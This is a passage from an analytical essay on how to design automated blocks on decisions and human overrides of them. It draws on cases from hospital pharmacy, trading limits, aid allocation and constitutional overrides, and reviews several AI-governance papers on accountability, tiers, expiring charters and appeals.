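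| Absolute block | The patient is safe, but a cancer patient who needs daily doses cannot have them | The trader cannot place the order, but may split it into two | Whoever set the rule |

Approval by a second person works best in both cases. Nothing happens to the patient before 8 a.m., so the delay does her no harm, and the pharmacist can settle the matter by asking whether she has cancer. The trade can wait 25 minutes, and the check takes about 15. If the client had called at 4.25, the same rule would have made the sale miss the auction.

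A firm can also apply several tiers to the same quantity. It might ask for a reason above $500m and require a risk manager's approval above $4bn. If it would never have to sell more than $50bn at once, it might block everything above that with no override. Citigroup's mistaken $444bn basket would have been far above the last limit.

The second person's job is harder when a learned model triggers the block. A pharmacist who sees only a risk score of 0.31 has nothing specific to ask the doctor and may defer to the software. A block that needs a second person's approval should therefore come with a fact this person can check, such as the recorded kidney function or the missing diagnosis.

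### Putting a name to the decision

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes making a named person answerable for every consequential decision that involves advanced AI. It focuses on the companies that develop the AI but also covers hospitals, banks and other users. Before anyone acts on a decision, the organization would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, and whether people can still stop the decision and undo it. It would add the outcome later.

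For a machine veto, such a record would need to name at least two people, the one responsible for the trigger and the one who can override it. In the atropine case, it would have shown before the patient arrived that the only override depended on one pharmacist.

Naming people can also make them too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. A pharmacist worried about her record might similarly refuse every override. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that reviewers judge a decision by the evidence available at the time, not by its outcome. This would help the pharmacist only if reviewers also examined the overrides she refused, since a wrongly refused override can look like a prevented error.

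They also propose placing a human supervisor inside each leading AI company, paid from a common fund, who could veto a short list of actions by the company or its AI systems, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. As far as they can see, no laboratory has yet said who outside the company can stop its actions. The plan leaves the detailed rules for later, including what evidence a veto requires, how long it lasts and how the company can appeal. It does say the supervisor should record decisions not to intervene as well as vetoes. Such a record would cover cases like Credit Suisse, where the Swiss financial regulator had worried about the bank for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

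By that reasoning, a power to stop counts as real only if someone has used it or tested it under independent observation. Hospitals could test overrides this way with little effort. For example, a manager could place a test order at three in the morning and time how long the on-call pharmacist takes to release it.

The evidence for the proposal is thin. An appendix lists fifty older institutions, from football referees to the jury that tests Britain's coins, but the authors describe them as illustrations, not proof that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of review proposed. A hospital would also have to define "consequential" narrowly, because a manager whose name appears on thousands of routine orders cannot have thought about each one.

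The paper's advice on AI agents is easier to adopt. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it. The Singapore government's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) similarly advises organisations to limit what an agent can reach and to require human approval for important steps, especially irreversible ones. Such approval lets a person block a machine, the reverse of a machine veto, but the framework also considers whether people can undo the harm, which is one of the tests in the table of tiers.

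*Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) sets a looser standard. Its framework, which so far exists only as a design, would require authorised people to supervise critical decisions, validate them or be able to override them. Someone may therefore supervise a block without having the power to lift it. A more useful criterion would make every model update traceable and reversible, so that engineers could restore an earlier trigger if a new one blocked too much.

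### A queue that rejects nobody

*AllotNet* describes a rule that software may queue humanitarian aid cases for review but may not reject anyone. The paper's results show that the software still has a veto in effect when there is not enough money for everyone.

In its largest demonstration, the model had $12m to divide among 400,000 invented households, of which 272,508 had too little to live on. It drew up aid plans for 109,650 of them. The model rejected nobody, but those plans used almost the whole budget and left the other 162,858 households in need without a plan.

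Households also did not receive plans in order of need. The model scored every household on how strongly it deserved help, and only 384 of the 1,000 highest-scoring households received a plan. The other 616 were slightly needier by some measures, but the model ranked plans by benefit per dollar, and these households cost more to support. Their typical monthly cost of living was about 1.5 times as high, mostly because larger families need more. One household with almost nothing ranked 281st by score and got no plan, while one that needed very little ranked 221,544th and got one.

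A reviewer who sees only the finished plans may approve each of them without discovering this. One person would need about five years to review them all, assuming five minutes a plan. Reviewers would learn more in less time if they were first shown the 616 households and asked whether the charity accepts the reason for leaving them out. The paper also tests a partial remedy, in which the system first selects households by need and then looks for the best plan for each. This reached more of the poorest households in some datasets and fewer in others.

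These figures show that a ban on rejection is not enough, because a queue with limited money or time also needs a rule for the cases that nobody reaches. The system has not yet learned from real people's judgements, so an actual aid programme could perform differently.

### Narrow triggers and independent overseers

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* proposes human vetoes that would stop institutions from sharing AI research for uses such as mass surveillance. Its model charter describes a university committee of three researchers, two experts in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer. A veto needs five of the eight votes within 30 days of someone raising a case. The committee publishes its decision and reconsiders it every year, and researchers can appeal to a separate board. Thirty days would be too long for reviewing a single drug order but reasonable for deciding which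 orders the software should block.

The paper's sample trigger shows how hard it is to write a narrow one. It applies if research has a direct application to autonomous weapons without meaningful human control "AND" a defence agency funded it, "OR" a defence organisation has approached the researcher, "OR" the publication discusses weapons. This could mean that every veto requires a direct application to such weapons, or that discussing weapons is enough by itself, which would cover even a paper that warns against them. Software would apply whichever reading its programmer chose, so a committee should test the wording on examples before anyone writes the code.

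In the paper's small mathematical model, six organisations in a chain that each cooperate 95 per cent of the time can enforce only about 13 per cent of their responsibility without a veto. The model assumes that a veto raises this to 100 per cent, so it does not show that a veto makes responsibility enforceable. Better support comes from precedents such as the boards that review medical research, which can stop a study before it begins. The paper acknowledges that these boards vary in quality and that their own institutions can influence them.

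In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) also focuses mainly on independence. Her example is the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up in 2020 to review its decisions about users' posts. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the rules on speech without consulting the board. She concludes that a company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review. A hospital committee that considers only cases sent by the software's supplier would have the same weakness.

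Stanger also proposes tiers, but hers set who may use an AI system's dangerous capabilities, not when the system may block someone. People would have to prove their identity to use the riskiest functions, while the rest would stay open to everyone. Her most useful idea for a machine veto is a charter that expires. In her example, a county historical society runs a small AI system for its archive under a three-year charter, and the system is retired unless the society's board votes to renew the charter. She says such practices are already in use in Taiwan, but the case she describes there is public consultation, not AI systems with expiring charters.

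### Who sets the rules, and for how long

The software's developer can supply the error rates for a trigger that blocks decisions, but has no special authority to say how many false blocks are acceptable. A hospital committee that sets the threshold should include people who see the exceptions, such as emergency doctors. Patients should also have a vote, since they can be harmed both when the software blocks a sound decision and when it lets a bad one through.

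Taiwan has shown one way to consult the public on such choices. In 2024 its government invited 447 citizens, chosen to reflect the population, to discuss online how platforms should deal with fraudulent advertisements made with AI. Stanger reports that support for compulsory transparency about algorithms fell by 27.5 points after participants weighed the drawbacks. A survey about a blocking threshold could also mislead if it did not explain the consequences of false blocks.

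A hospital can publish its dose limits in full, because doctors gain nothing by evading them. If a bank published the exact fraud score at which it holds a payment, it would help fraudsters keep their payments just below that score. The bank could instead publish the kinds of payment it holds, how many of the held payments turn out to be genuine and how long customers wait, and show the full rule to its regulator.

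Every trigger should have an owner and an expiry date. Moving an expired trigger to a weaker tier would be safer than removing it, because patients could die if a safety limit disappeared when a committee missed a meeting. An absolute block, for example, could become one that a pharmacist can release, and stay that way until the committee reviews its record. Retraining a learned trigger should start a new expiry period, because the committee approved the earlier version.

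People need two forms of appeal. Someone has to be able to correct the present case quickly, and someone else has to consider afterwards whether the trigger itself is wrong. The person affected should be able to start either process, since a doctor may have moved on to other patients and a bank may have little reason to reconsider. In the speculative essay *Democracy as a Governance Algorithm*, Staunæs goes further, calling a system democratic only if the people it governs can interrupt and reconfigure it. A single customer should not be able to rewrite a bank's fraud controls, but the bank could promise to suspend a trigger after a certain number of successful appeals against it, until someone has reviewed it.

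A system with a veto should have no control over its own audit, amendment or removal. There is a precedent in Britain, where the House of Lords could delay a reduction in its own power but not prevent it. In 1949 the Commons used the Parliament Act 1911 to cut the time the Lords could delay legislation from two years to one, although the Lords had rejected the change. Commands to inspect, change or switch off an AI system should go through a separate route that the system does not check.

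People restrained by a veto should not be able to change it on their own. Some of Citigroup's traders did this with an order limit. Changing such a limit should require someone outside the trading desk. Similarly, a doctor should not be able to raise a dose limit to get one prescription through.

### How these designs can fail

Emergency powers can become routine. In 1982 Quebec, which had opposed Canada's new constitution, passed a single act that applied the section 33 override to all its existing laws. For the next few years, it also routinely added an override declaration to new laws. The Supreme Court later accepted that one act could cover many laws and that the legislature did not have to give reasons. The requirement to declare an override openly therefore did little to limit its use. The time limit did more, because a later government let most of the declarations lapse.

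Hospitals have had similar trouble with drug cabinets, which some nurses override when nothing is urgent. A hospital can decide in advance how many emergency overrides will prompt a review. The small hospital in the atropine case could expect about two false blocks a year on urgent night orders. If its doctors used the emergency override 20 times in a year, either the trigger would be wrong far more often than the managers believed or doctors would be using the override for convenience. Reviewers could find out which by reading the 20 cases. If most of the overrides were justified, making the override harder to use would be a mistake.

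Second signatures often add little. In a 2021 study, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses at an Australian children's hospital. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses the researchers observed. The second nurse checked only about 1 per cent of these independently. For more than 90 per cent, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the check. Among these doses, the researchers found no clear link between checking and fewer errors.

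A better procedure would have the pharmacist work out the dose before seeing the doctor's order. This takes longer, so a hospital could do it only for a few dangerous drugs. The hospital could also plant mistaken orders to test whether pharmacists are paying attention, as airport security software does by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. If a pharmacist releases 10 of 20 planted mistakes, she is probably overriding about half of the software's correct blocks on real orders too. The planted orders would have to be for imaginary patients, and the software would have to cancel them before anyone prepared the drug.

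A hold also acts as an absolute veto on any decision that has to take effect before the hold ends. A British government in its last year before an election usually cannot use the Parliament Acts for a new bill, because too little time is left to pass it twice, so the Lords' delay is close to an absolute veto. The 30-minute hold had the same effect on the $5bn sale.

Software could reduce this problem by having the user enter when the decision must take effect and finding a reviewer before then. The designers must also choose what happens if nobody responds. The daily methotrexate order should stay blocked, because missing a dose does little harm and taking it every day could be fatal. But an order for 20 mg of atropine for a poisoned patient should go through after a minute or two, even if the committee that made this rule knows it will one day release a mistaken order.
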